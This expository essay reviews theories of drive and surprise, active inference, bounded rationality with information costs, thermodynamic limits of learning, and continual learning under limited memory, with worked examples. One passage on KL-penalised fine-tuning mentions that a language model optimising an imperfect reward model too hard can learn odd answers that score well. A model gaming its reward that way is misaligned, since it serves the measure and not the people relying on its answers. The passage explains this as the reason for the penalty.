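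Keramati and Gutkin propose that drive and surprise are equivalent. Suppose that evolution has led a species to occupy each bodily state H with a probability p(H) proportional to e^(−D(H)), where D(H) is the drive in that state. The surprise of a state, −ln p(H), is then its drive plus a constant, so reducing the drive means moving to less surprising states. We could turn almost any drive into a probability distribution this way, so the equivalence mostly restates drive in terms of probability. During a long famine, hunger is common but drive is still high, so p must describe the states the species evolved to occupy rather than the states its members are in now.

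Calculating surprise can be hard, because an observation may have many possible causes and the agent would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. It can instead work with a quantity called variational free energy. If s is a possible cause and q(s) is the agent's current belief about it, this is

F = Σ q(s) log [q(s)/p(o, s)] = −log p(o) + KL(q‖p(s|o)).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the agent's belief to the correct belief after the observation. It can't be negative, so F is always at least as large as the surprise. Despite its name, variational free energy is a measure of information, in bits if the logarithms are to base 2, and has no direct connection with the energy that an animal gets from food. (A related quantity serves as a price on deliberation in some theories of decision-making.)

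An animal's model might assign a probability of 0.8 to being fed and 0.2 to having fasted. The animal expects a low blood-sugar reading 10% of the time when fed and 90% of the time after fasting, so a low reading has an overall probability of 0.26 and a surprise of 1.94 bits. If the animal gets a low reading and keeps its original beliefs, its free energy is 2.69 bits. Updating its probability of having fasted to 0.69, the correct value, reduces free energy to 1.94 bits. No further change of belief can lower free energy, but the animal can eat, and a normal reading afterwards has a surprise of only 0.43 bits.

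A well-known objection is that an agent that avoids surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen. Defenders of the theory reply that surprise depends on the kind of creature. An animal's model includes regular meals and a normal level of blood sugar, so the longer the animal stays in the room, the more surprising its body's signals become. The animal may also expect daylight, which would make the darkness itself surprising. Later versions of active inference also favour actions that provide information, and an empty room provides little.

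The reply works only if the animal has suitable expectations. In the example, a low reading is about 1.5 bits more surprising than a normal one. If the view outside were 2 bits more surprising than darkness, the hungry animal would still face less surprise by staying in. The theory therefore needs to specify how strongly the animal expects each observation, much as homeostatic reinforcement learning needs set points and weights.

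Some of these expectations also have to be resistant to learning. An animal that revised them all to fit its experience could stop finding starvation surprising. A language model in pretraining can lower its average surprise only by changing its probabilities, whereas an active-inference agent can also change what it observes. The agent has a reason to do so only if some of its expectations don't adapt to whatever happens.

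### Choosing one's own goals

Bodily needs don't obviously explain curiosity or friendship. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards with a corresponding regulatory system, and that a parent may sacrifice its own stability for its offspring. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) doubts that any single objective, even reproductive fitness, explains all intelligent behaviour. He proposes that agents create their own objectives using a "subjective function", a higher-level objective that depends on the agent's own state and determines which goal it pursues next.

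In his main example, the agent chooses a goal and gets a reward of 1 whenever it is at that goal. Let V be the true value of pursuing the goal, meaning the expected discounted reward, and let V̂ be the agent's estimate of it. At each step the agent's prediction error is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next situation, minus the estimate for the current one. When we add up the discounted errors, the intermediate estimates cancel, much like the intermediate drives in Keramati and Gutkin's proof. The expected total is

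U = V − V̂.

This analysis assumes that the agent's estimates change slowly enough to be treated as fixed. A goal worth 0.8 that the agent values at 0.5 has a U of 0.3, so it is attractive. Once the agent learns to value the goal correctly, U falls to zero and the agent turns to other goals. A goal that the agent knows to be impossible also has a U of zero. The agent should therefore prefer goals that it can achieve but hasn't yet mastered. It also can't make itself permanently satisfied by declaring everything rewarding, because it would soon expect those rewards.

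Gershman supports the idea with existing psychological experiments. In one, four- and five-year-olds entered a room with pencils on the wall, some within easy reach and others so high that the children had to jump for them. Most children who were told to get a pencil took an easy one, but those invited to play tended to jump for the high ones. Jumping is a poor way to collect pencils, but its results are less predictable, so it might teach a child more.

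The theory's predictions about whether people and animals seek information are harder to test. In one experiment, pigeons preferred an option that gave food half the time to one that always did, provided that a coloured light signalled in advance whether food was coming. But people at risk of Huntington's disease often avoid genetic tests. Gershman suggests that the pigeons underestimated their prospects, so they could expect good surprises, while the people overestimated theirs. Some evidence supports the claim about people, since those at risk tend to underestimate their danger. But unless researchers measure the estimates separately, the theory can explain either behaviour after the fact. Gershman also says that the theory isn't yet a practical algorithm, and that it's still unclear whether it can handle large numbers of goals.

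Expected prediction error, U, would be a dangerous sole objective for an animal. A hungry animal that knows where to find its usual meal expects no surprise there, so U gives it no reason to go. Gershman's more general version, αV + (1 − α)U, avoids this problem by giving some weight α to value, V. Hunger can then affect the choice if it is part of the state on which value depends. Gershman suggests that α may differ between people. It might also make sense for α to vary with an animal's energy reserve, since pursuing surprises is less risky for a well-fed animal than for a starving one.

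Committing to one goal also makes planning easier, because the agent has fewer possibilities to consider until it reaches the goal. But the agent may persist with a bad choice, as people often do. Gershman notes that this persistence may be useful when an agent has little capacity for computation, since reconsidering its goals would use some of that capacity.

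## Decisions when thinking has a price

Reconsidering a goal uses computation, and so does deciding whether to reconsider it. To put exactly the right amount of thought into a decision, an agent would first have to calculate that amount, and before that, how long to spend on the calculation, and so on. Theories of decision-making with limited resources need a way to avoid this regress. They also need to set a penalty for thinking, which may or may not be measured in energy.

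### Choosing a program, not an action

Economists traditionally assume perfect rationality, meaning that an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that no agent can be perfectly rational in a realistic environment, because choosing takes time. AI researchers often settled for calculative rationality, in which a program eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started. A chess program can meet this standard even if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move.

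The statistician I. J. Good proposed that decisions should account for the resources used in deliberation. His ideal agent finds the best combination of calculations and action for each decision. But finding that combination also takes calculation and is often harder than the original problem, so the regress returns.

Russell and Subramanian avoid it by optimising the program instead of the action. Let L_M be the set of programs that a machine M can run, and let V(l, M, E) be the utility that M achieves by running program l in environment E. The bounded-optimal program is

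l\* = arg max V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M.

Slow thinking needs no separate penalty here. If a program deliberates while a predator approaches, the result lowers V.

A designer solves this problem once, or selection produces a good solution without any calculation, and the agent just runs the resulting program. The fly's rule for switching between memories is a small example. Jiang and colleagues tuned it in simulation, and the fly only has to apply it.

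Designing a program takes work, but one good program can guide any number of decisions. Finding the best one may still be very hard. Russell and Subramanian find it for a restricted class of machines, using automated mail sorting as their example. They also define a weaker standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor, it does as well as the best program does on the original machine, at least on sufficiently hard problems.

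Limited resources can also change which behaviour is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each do better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. If they play a fixed number of rounds and have unlimited computing power, the only equilibrium is for both to betray. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman showing that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a machine with a limited number of internal states.

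### How long to keep looking

Resource-rational analysis, which the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, applies the same idea to human minds. A researcher describes the problem people face, lists the methods their brains could use and the mental resources each would need, and finds the one that best balances utility against the resources used. The researcher then compares this method with what people do and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

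*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) illustrates such a calculation with an urn of balls numbered from 1 to 10. Numbers near 5 are common, and fewer than 2% of the balls are 10s. The agent draws a ball, notes its number and puts it back, as many times as it likes. Its utility is the highest number it has seen, minus 0.02 for each draw.

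If F(v) is the probability that one ball is numbered v or lower, then F(v)^m is the probability that all m balls are. The expected highest number is therefore 10 minus the sum of F(v)^m for v from 1 to 9.

| Draws | Expected highest number | After paying for the draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.94 | 4.92 |
| 10 | 8.25 | 8.05 |
| 35 | 9.33 | 8.63 |
| 100 | 9.84 | 7.84 |

The best fixed number of draws is about 35. After that, another draw raises the expected maximum by less than 0.02. If each draw reduced the payoff by 0.1, the best number would be 11.

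An agent that looks at each ball before deciding whether to continue can do better. With an 8 in hand, another draw gains 0.074 on average, so the agent should continue. With a 9, only a 10 would improve on it, and another draw gains 0.019 on average, slightly less than the utility that drawing subtracts. The best program therefore stops at the first 9 or 10. On average, it takes 18 draws and leaves a utility of 8.97.

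The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of strategy satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. Here satisficing is the optimal program, although people often contrast it with optimising. The 35-draw program is best only for an agent that can't use what it has seen to decide when to stop. The result of a resource-rational analysis therefore depends on which methods the researcher thinks the brain can use and on the resources those methods require.

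### Can a cost explain any behaviour?

A common objection is that a suitable penalty can make almost any behaviour look optimal. If agents fix their number of draws in advance, making three draws is optimal when the penalty per draw is 0.5, and making 100 is optimal when it is about 0.003. No penalty on draws can explain an agent that sees a 9 and chooses to keep a 3, but a researcher could account for that choice by adding a penalty for remembering high numbers.

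In *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, Gottwald and Braun (2020) acknowledge a version of this problem. The general theory doesn't determine the cost function. Choices reveal a person's utility function only under strong assumptions, for example that history and context make no difference. If the cost and utility functions are both free to vary, a good fit provides little evidence that the agent is using its resources well.

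The best way to test a cost estimated in one situation is to use it to predict behaviour in another. If a person's draws from one urn imply a cost of 0.02, the same cost should predict how long they will draw from an urn with different balls. Researchers can also compare theoretical information costs with reaction times or planning times. The fly model hasn't yet passed a test of this kind, because its starvation curve is an assumption.

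### A price on leaving the default

Ortega and Braun also propose a more general cost, based on how far deliberation moves an agent from its default behaviour. Let p0(x) be the probability that the agent chooses option x without thinking, p(x) the probability after thinking, and U(x) the utility of x. The agent maximises

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) KL(p‖p0).

The first term is expected utility. The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the second term measures the change from p0 to p in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Each nat lowers the objective by 1/β, so a high β means that the penalty for thinking is small.

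The solution is

p(x) = p0(x)e^(βU(x))/Z,

where Z is the sum of p0(x)e^(βU(x)) over all options and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this solution p\*. For any other choice of p, the objective equals

(1/β) [log Z − KL(p‖p\*)].

Since the divergence can't be negative, the objective is highest when p = p\*.

Suppose there are two options with utilities 1 and 0, and the agent chooses each half the time by default.

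| | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the better option | 73% | 98% |
| Information used | 0.11 nats | 0.60 nats |
| Charge for that information | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Expected utility minus charge | 0.62 | 0.83 |

Always choosing the better option would take 0.69 nats. At β = 1, this would leave a utility of 0.31, less than the 0.5 the agent gets without thinking. Choosing the worse option 27% of the time is optimal at this β.

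As β rises towards infinity, the penalty on processing information disappears and the agent always chooses the best option, as in traditional economics. As β falls towards zero, the penalty grows until the agent keeps its default behaviour, whatever the utilities are. At values of β between these limits, the default still affects choices. For example, an agent that chooses the better option 10% of the time by default would choose it 23% of the time at β = 1 and 86% at β = 4.

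Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm in the cost from three assumptions: the cost of reaching an outcome depends only on its probability, less probable outcomes cost more, and making a change in two steps costs as much as making it in one. Narrowing eight equally likely options to one therefore costs the same as halving the number of options three times.

This objective seems to bring back the regress, since maximising expected utility minus a penalty is harder than maximising expected utility alone. Ortega and Braun reply that the agent needn't know about the objective. It might pick options at random from its default behaviour and keep the best one when its time runs out. With two equally likely options, six random picks include the better one 98% of the time, which is about how often an agent with β = 4 would choose it. An observer can then describe the agent as balancing utility against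 information, although the agent never calculated either.

The penalty on information should vary with an animal's energy reserve. Learning the same lesson is more dangerous for a hungry fly than for a well-fed one, so β should fall as the reserve falls. Ortega and Braun's mathematics allows a different β for each decision, but a researcher would have to work out from the risk of starvation how β should vary.

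### The same formula in language-model training

When developers fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, they often penalize it for moving away from a reference model, usually the version from before this stage of training. They maximize the expected reward minus a constant times KL(p‖p0), where p is the new model's distribution over answers and p0 is the reference model's. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, give the general form of this objective, with a default policy in place of the reference model, and call the constant α. Developers usually call it β, but it corresponds to 1/β in the formula above.

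The penalty has a different purpose in fine-tuning. A reward model is an imperfect measure of quality, and a language model that optimises it too hard may learn to write strange answers that score well. The penalty limits this by keeping the language model close to the reference model.

The penalty measures how far a model has moved from the reference model, not how much energy it uses. Two fine-tuned models of the same size use about the same electricity to write answers of the same length, even if one has moved much further from the reference. Calculating the penalty takes extra energy, because the reference model also has to evaluate the answers.

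### Two kinds of free energy

Ortega and Braun's objective resembles Helmholtz free energy from physics, which is a system's energy minus the product of its temperature and entropy. Helmholtz free energy measures how much of the system's energy can do useful work. Because of this resemblance, researchers call the objective, with its sign reversed, a free energy. Active inference uses a different quantity, variational free energy.

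Gottwald and Braun explain that one can convert either formula into the other. Variational free energy compares a distribution q with a reference function φ whose values needn't add up to 1. It is lowest when q is proportional to φ. If we set φ(x) = p0(x)e^(βU(x)), then at β = 1, φ is 1.36 and 0.5 for the two options in the example. Scaling these values to add up to 1 gives 73% and 27%, the same probabilities as before.

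But the theories interpret the formula differently. Ortega and Braun treat the divergence as a use of limited resources, so the best choice depends on how scarce those resources are. An agent with unlimited computing power abandons its default and always picks the best option. Variational free energy has no term for resource use. In the earlier example, an animal with unlimited computing power would still assign a 69% probability to having fasted, because that is the correct belief. Limited computing power would only make its belief less accurate.

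The theories can also favour different actions. Active inference describes an animal's goals as a desired distribution over observations, and in an early version the animal tries to match that distribution. If the distribution gives 80% to being fed and 20% to being hungry, the animal would prefer a place where it eats on 80% of days to one where it eats every day. An agent that assigns higher utility to being fed than to being hungry would prefer to eat every day.

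Later versions of active inference add a term that penalises unpredictable observations, and others combine the desired distribution with the animal's model in different ways. Gottwald and Braun found that these versions behave very differently even in simple simulated environments. To predict what an animal will do, a researcher therefore has to specify the reference function as well as assume that the animal minimises free energy.

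### From bits to joules

The cost in Ortega and Braun's objective could stand for energy, time, money or the number of options an agent considers. Gaining the same amount of information can take very different amounts of any of these. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, give the example of searching a list. Finding one name among 1,024 removes 10 bits of uncertainty. Checking the names in order takes about 512 comparisons on average, while repeatedly halving an alphabetical list takes about 10.

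Gottwald and Braun show that many cost functions increase as uncertainty falls, and that splitting a decision into steps can reduce some of these costs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence stays the same however one splits the decision. They suggest that it may represent the part of the cost that no strategy can remove. For an agent with a poor strategy, this could be a small part of the total.

A single penalty also can't show how to weigh several resources against each other. A program that saves electricity may need more memory or take longer. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft, proposes an objective that subtracts separate penalties for observation, action, computation and memory. This makes the trade-offs explicit, but someone still has to choose the weight of each penalty.

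Ortega and Braun take their conversion between information and energy from physics. They imagine a gas molecule that can be anywhere in a box, and a piston that pushes it into a fraction p of the volume. This fixes −log₂ p bits of information about the molecule's location. At a constant temperature T, the piston must do at least −kT ln p of work, where k is the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy. Turning a coin, opening a door or pointing a train north or south could also store one bit, but turning a train takes far more energy than moving a molecule.

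### Landauer's limit

Pushing the molecule into one half of the box takes kT ln 2 of work. The physicist Rolf Landauer concluded that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat. *Dissipative Learning* (2026) gives this minimum as 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin (about 27°C).

The limit applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle avoid it by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. The computer would still be subject to the limit when it cleared its memory for another task.

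Landauer's limit also doesn't depend on whether the information was useful. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, connect the energy that a system wastes with how well its memory predicts the future. They consider a system that responds to a changing signal from its environment. Its memory, I_mem, is the information that its current state contains about the signal's current value. Its predictive information, I_pred, is the information that the same state contains about the signal's next value. When the signal changes, the average energy wasted is

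kT ln 2 × (I_mem − I_pred),

with information in bits.

Suppose a signal has two equally common values and the system keeps a nearly perfect record of the current one, so its memory is 1 bit. If the signal stays the same from one step to the next 90% of the time, the record holds about 0.53 bits of information on the next value. The other 0.47 bits correspond to about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of waste per step. The whole bit is wasted if the next value is completely random, and none of it is wasted if the signal never changes.

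The waste arises because a system could in principle use its information about the signal to do work. When the signal changes, the system can use only the part of that information that also applies to the new value. The sum of these losses over time is a lower bound on the total waste, because the system can waste more energy as it settles between changes. Still and colleagues use the result to strengthen Landauer's limit. A system with memory can approach the original limit only if everything it remembers about the current signal also helps to predict the next value.

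The result holds for systems far from equilibrium and for any kind of signal, provided the system starts in equilibrium, stays in contact with surroundings at one temperature, and changes in a way that depends only on its present state and the current signal. The system must also be unable to affect the signal, which excludes most of what makes learning useful to an animal, since a fly that avoids an odour changes what it will smell next.

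*On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) calls the result a powerful argument for the emergence of predictive agents. The argument may be weaker than that, because a system with no memory also wastes nothing in this sense. The conclusion of Still and colleagues applies only to systems that need a memory for some other reason. The formula also doesn't distinguish useful predictions from useless ones, so storing predictable but irrelevant facts doesn't add to this kind of waste.

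### How little energy could learning take?

Recent work applies these ideas to training. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, study a program that fits a straight line through the origin to a set of data points. The program then erases the data and keeps only the slope. The minimum energy is

kT ln 2 × [H(data) − H(slope)],

where H is entropy in bits. For example, if there are 1,000 independent points with 40 bits of entropy each, and the slope has 20 bits, the minimum is about 10⁻¹⁶ joules.

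Almost all of this comes from erasing the data, so the minimum grows with the number of points and the precision of the numbers. It is lower when the data contain less noise. The result assumes that the computer stays in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings and starts and ends with the same average energy. It also leaves out the intermediate steps, so a real computer would use more.

Training the slope by small gradient steps gives a similar result. Each step overwrites the old slope, but the entropies of the intermediate slopes cancel in the sum over steps. The minimum energy again depends mainly on how many examples the program processes. D'Ambrosia and colleagues then weigh this energy against the value of a more accurate model. Noise limits how far the prediction error can fall, so additional data can require more energy than the improvement is worth.

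Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, reaches a different conclusion for a different kind of machine, a theoretical network in which each layer is a set of physical variables with elastic connections. The network calculates an answer by settling into its lowest-energy state. Each input has only one such state, so the network doesn't have to erase an old answer. If the input changes slowly enough, calculating an answer takes no net energy.

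Learning always takes some energy. Different training examples pull a network's parameters in different directions, and the resulting movement releases some heat however slowly the training proceeds. Tkachenko estimates that learning releases at least a few kT of heat per parameter. In simulations of a small network that recognised handwritten digits, learning failed when the heat released per parameter was below about this amount.

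His estimates for a language model with 671 billion parameters show how far present hardware is from either kind of limit.

| | Energy per training token (joules) |
|---|---|
| Current hardware | 10⁻¹ |
| Landauer's limit for ordinary digital operations | 10⁻⁸ |
| Tkachenko's network at its fastest useful speed | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Tkachenko's network in the slow limit | 10⁻²² |

These figures are only orders of magnitude. At kT per parameter, the entire training run would use about 3 billionths of a joule in the slow limit, whereas current hardware uses on the order of a trillion joules. The lower figures assume ideal materials and leave out control, error correction and the energy needed to hold the parameters in place after training. The theory also doesn't cover attention, which lets a language model relate different parts of a text.

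D'Ambrosia and colleagues attribute the minimum mainly to erasing data, while Tkachenko attributes it to setting parameters. The two results don't conflict, because they apply to different machines and count different things, but they show how much a minimum depends on what one includes. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that a learner can store new information using very little energy if someone else has already cleared its memory, so leaving out the energy for clearing it makes learning look more efficient than it is. With everything included, a bound derived by Goldt and Seifert links the information a learner gains to the total entropy that it and its surroundings produce.

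### Why the limit doesn't explain the fly

The estimate of 10 millijoules per bit for a fly's long-term memory is about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ times Landauer's limit. The estimate is very uncertain, but no plausible correction would bring it near the limit. Even if only a millionth of the energy went into the memory, the fly would still use more than a trillion times the limit.

According to Still and colleagues, one ATP molecule releases about 20 times kT. That would be enough to erase about 28 bits at Landauer's limit, whereas the estimate for the fly implies that each bit takes more than 10¹⁷ molecules.

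Living things don't always use so much more energy than the physical minimum. Still and colleagues point to two molecular machines, a rotating enzyme and a protein that pulls loads inside cells, whose maximum force is close to the most their fuel could provide. A fly's memory has to form quickly, last for days despite the constant replacement of proteins, and change what the fly does, and Landauer's limit doesn't account for any of these requirements.

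If the fly's energy use were near Landauer's limit, its reserve would have no effect on what it should learn. One joule, roughly a full reserve, could erase 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. In Ortega and Braun's terms, β would be practically infinite for a hungry fly as well as a full one. But hunger changes which memories real flies form. A theory of what a fly should learn therefore has to include how much energy it takes to change a fly's brain, which only experiments can determine.

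A computer that erases data can't use less energy than Landauer's limit. But the limit is so low that it permits learning that uses almost no energy, and it doesn't show whether a fly could form an equally good memory with much less energy than it uses now.

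## Learning with too little capacity for the world

An agent with all the energy it needs can still run out of memory or computing time. If everything it needs to know fits within those limits, the agent can in principle learn it once and stop. Otherwise, it may do better to keep learning for as long as it operates, forgetting some things to make room for others.

### When learning can end

Researchers often measure a learner by its *regret*, which is how far, on average, it falls short of a benchmark that is given the information the learner is trying to find. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) call this information the learning target in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. For an agent predicting tosses of an unfamiliar coin, the target is the coin's chance of landing heads.

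An agent with unlimited memory and computation can often bring its regret close to zero. If the score is cross-entropy and the agent makes the best use of its data, its average regret over T predictions is at most

H(χ)/T,

where H(χ) is the entropy of the learning target χ. A target with 100 bits of entropy can therefore add at most 0.1 bits to the average loss over 1,000 predictions, and 0.01 bits over 10,000. Eventually the agent predicts about as well as the benchmark and has almost nothing left to learn.

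Learning doesn't end if the target keeps changing. Suppose someone occasionally swaps the coin for a new one without telling the agent. The agent's knowledge of the old coin is then useless, and the agent has to start learning again.

Learning may also never end if the target is fixed but too large to store. This is the idea behind the *big world hypothesis* of Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* as the world being bigger than the agent. An agent in such a world may be unable to store the best fixed solution, so it should keep adjusting an approximate one to its recent experience.

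### Average reward with limited computation

Kumar and colleagues propose an objective for such an agent. If R_t is the reward at step t, the agent should maximise the expected value of

(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)/T

as T grows without limit, while staying within a fixed amount of computation per step. One of their examples is a program that predicts the next day's electricity price and gets a lower reward for larger errors.

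Researchers commonly test continual learning by checking how well a network still performs old tasks. Under the objective considered here, forgetting a task that never returns does no harm. Forgetting a task that does return does little harm if the agent can relearn it quickly, as a programmer might relearn an old language for a year-long project.

A long-run average is also unaffected by performance over any finite period. An agent that performs badly for its first 10,000 steps can have the same average as one that performs well from the start. A fly's early mistakes can kill it, so an objective such as expected lifetime suits it better. Average reward suits a system that someone else keeps running, like the price forecaster.

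The agent can't reread its whole history at every step, because the history keeps growing. It has to rely on its *agent state*, which is everything it carries from one step to the next, including its weights and any stored examples. The agent's *information capacity* is the most information about the past that this state can hold. An agent with finite capacity can't even keep an exact running average of coin tosses forever, because the number of possible averages grows with the number of tosses.

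### Missing information and poor inference

Suppose a complete weather history would reveal whether it will rain tomorrow, but an agent has kept only a clue that is right 80% of the time. When the clue points to rain, the agent should give rain a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of 0.72 bits. If it gives 0.6 instead, its average loss is 0.85 bits. Missing information accounts for 0.72 bits of that loss, and poor inference accounts for the other 0.13.

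Kumar and colleagues show that prediction error always splits in this way. Let P\* be the best prediction from the full history, P̃ the best prediction from the agent state, and P the agent's actual prediction. On average,

KL(P\*‖P) = KL(P\*‖P̃) + KL(P̃‖P).

The term KL(P\*‖P̃) measures missing information, which the agent can reduce only by remembering more or different things. The term KL(P̃‖P) measures poor inference, which the agent can reduce by calculating better. Kumar and colleagues also prove that remembering can't lower the average loss by more than the amount of information in the agent state. An agent with a one-bit state can therefore gain at most one bit per prediction on average.

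An agent can lack information because it forgot it or because it never took it in. Kumar and colleagues call the second failure *implasticity*. Each time the agent updates its state, the forgetting error is the information about the future that was in the old state but is in neither the new state nor the latest observation. The implasticity error is the information about the future that is in the latest observation but not in the new state. Neither error includes information that later observations supply. An agent can therefore discard most of its past without forgetting error, as long as what it discards wouldn't have improved its predictions.

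### Tracking a drifting quantity

With limited capacity, taking in new information often means losing old information. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that tracks a quantity θ, which drifts according to

θ_{t+1} = ηθ_t + V_{t+1}.

V is a random change, scaled so that θ always has a variance of 1, and η is a constant slightly below 1. The closer η is to 1, the slower the drift. The agent gets readings Y of the quantity, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. Its state is a single number U, which it updates by

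U_{t+1} = U_t + α(Y_{t+1} − U_t) + Q_{t+1}.

The step size α determines how far each reading moves the estimate. Q is the rounding error from storing U with limited precision. Kumar and colleagues approximate this error as random noise.

If the agent could store U exactly, it would have no forgetting error, because the new state and the latest reading would determine the old state. Kumar and colleagues instead limit the state to 2 nats (about 2.9 bits) of information about past readings. As the step size increases from near zero, the implasticity error falls because the agent gives more weight to new readings, and the forgetting error rises because it keeps less of the old ones. Both trends reverse slightly when the step size is close to 1.

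The best step size depends on how fast θ drifts. It is about 0.59 when η is 0.9, 0.47 when η is 0.95, and 0.25 when η is 0.99. At the slowest of these drifts (η = 0.99), a reading still has about 6% of its original weight after ten more readings. At the fastest (η = 0.9), it has about 0.01%, because by then it gives almost no information about the current value.

In this example, the best step size doesn't depend on the agent's capacity, because at a given capacity rounding blurs the estimate by the same proportion whatever the step size. The drift determines how quickly the agent should discount old readings, and limited memory only makes its estimate less accurate.

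### Dividing a small memory

Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, find the smallest possible error in a more general version of this problem. For a single quantity, the lowest long-run mean squared error is

M + e^(−2B)(Σ − M),

where B is the agent's capacity, Σ is the error with no memory at all and M is the error with unlimited memory. (The paper gives B in bits, but the formula works only if B is in nats.) Each extra bit removes three quarters of the remaining avoidable error. For the drifting quantity with η = 0.95, the formula gives these errors for an estimate made just after a reading:

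| Capacity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 1 bit | 0.33 |
| 2 bits | 0.17 |
| 3 bits | 0.12 |
| Unlimited | 0.11 |

An agent that tracks several independent quantities should use its capacity wherever the most avoidable error remains. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, an agent tracks 300 quantities, with η equal to 0.99 for 100 of them, 0.95 for another 100 and 0.9 for the rest. The random changes are the same size for all of them, so the quantities with the highest η stray furthest from their average and take longest to return, and remembering them removes the most error. By the formula, these quantities should get all the capacity until the total reaches about 118 bits, and those with the lowest η should get none until it reaches about 223. An agent with 100 bits should therefore ignore two thirds of the quantities, even though it gets readings of them all.

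These results describe an ideal agent that already knows how fast each quantity drifts and how noisy the readings are. A real agent would have to learn both, and storing them would take up some of its capacity. Wen and colleagues also limit the average amount of information in the state, which is easier to analyse than a memory of fixed size.

Ignoring part of the world can also be the best policy when the world never changes. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) models a learner that tries to find out which of N possibilities is true. The learner has M memory states, receives a noisy signal in each period, and moves between memory states by a rule designed in advance to give the best long-run results. With unlimited memory, it would eventually become certain of the truth. With limited memory, it still almost always guesses correctly if N is small compared with M. When N is larger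 relative to M, it keeps making mistakes however many signals it receives, and in some cases it should never guess certain possibilities.

Leung compares this to overconfidence. A person might never consider that she is the weak member of her team, and use the team's results only to judge her teammate. If she had good reason to think herself competent and has little memory, this may be the best way to use that memory. The model shows that such ignorance can be optimal, but not that real overconfidence arises this way.

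### Adapting in a world that doesn't change

Limited capacity can also make constant adaptation worthwhile even when the world follows fixed rules. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a sequence of zeros and ones that switches value with a fixed but unknown probability p. Suppose p has a 60% chance of being 0.1 and a 40% chance of being 0.9. An agent with plenty of memory soon works out p and predicts the next value correctly 90% of the time.

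An agent with one bit of memory can store the latest value, but then has no room for what it has learned about p. It should predict that the value will stay the same, which is right 58% of the time on average, though it can do slightly better by skipping some updates at random. It keeps replacing its one remembered value forever, and its regret never disappears.

Suppose electricity prices follow two seasonal patterns and a forecaster's network is too small to store both. It could learn a compromise and stop, or relearn each pattern when the season arrives. The compromise is right 75% of the time, while relearning gives 20 days at 60% followed by 90% for the rest of the season. If each season lasts 180 days, relearning is right 87% of the time. If each lasts only 30 days, relearning is right 70% of the time and the compromise is better. Continual adaptation therefore helps only if each situation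 lasts long enough for the accuracy gained after relearning to outweigh the accuracy lost during it.

### An agent inside its environment

Lewandowski and colleagues object that information capacity is hard to measure or enforce outside simple examples, and that a fixed limit makes it harder to study the benefits of larger agents. They propose a setting where every agent is limited because it is part of its environment.

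Their example of a suitable environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. These rules can simulate any computer, so a pattern of cells could in principle carry out an agent's calculations. The pattern would occupy a finite region with a finite number of possible states, so the grid would always be larger than the agent. Lewandowski and colleagues use the grid to reason about agents and don't suggest building one there.

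They also propose an objective, *interactivity*, that needs no external reward. It is

K(future) − K(future | past),

where K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour over some period, and K(future | past) is the length when the program can also use the agent's past behaviour. An agent that always does the same thing has low interactivity because a short program can produce its behaviour without the past. An agent that acts randomly also has low interactivity, because its past doesn't help. The agent needs behaviour that is complex but predictable from its history.

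Lewandowski and colleagues propose that interactivity measures a capacity for continual adaptation, though they call this idea speculative. But an agent that chose 1,000 random bits once and then repeated them forever would have an interactivity of nearly 1,000 bits, despite never responding to anything new. This is because producing the next 1,000 bits from scratch would take a program about 1,000 bits long, while a very short program could copy them from the past.

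Because no program can calculate K in general, they use prediction errors instead. They compare two copies of a predictor that forecasts the agent's behaviour, one frozen and one that keeps learning. Interactivity is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. They prove that an agent with this objective does worse if it stops learning. For the predictor, this follows almost directly from the definition, because if neither copy learns, their errors are the same and interactivity is zero. In the electricity example, the reward comes from accurate forecasts, so the definition doesn't settle whether continued learning helps.

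The experiment has no external environment. Each action is a list of 1,000 numbers, and at each step a network takes the agent's previous action and produces the next one. Training pushes the network towards actions that the learning copy of the predictor can predict over the next ten steps but the frozen copy can't.

Lewandowski and colleagues compared deep linear networks, whose layers only add and multiply by constants, with ReLU networks, which also replace negative numbers with zero and are more typical of deep learning. The linear networks sustained their interactivity by producing slowly changing waves. The ReLU networks' interactivity collapsed, and their actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear networks wider raised their interactivity slightly, and making them deeper raised it a lot.

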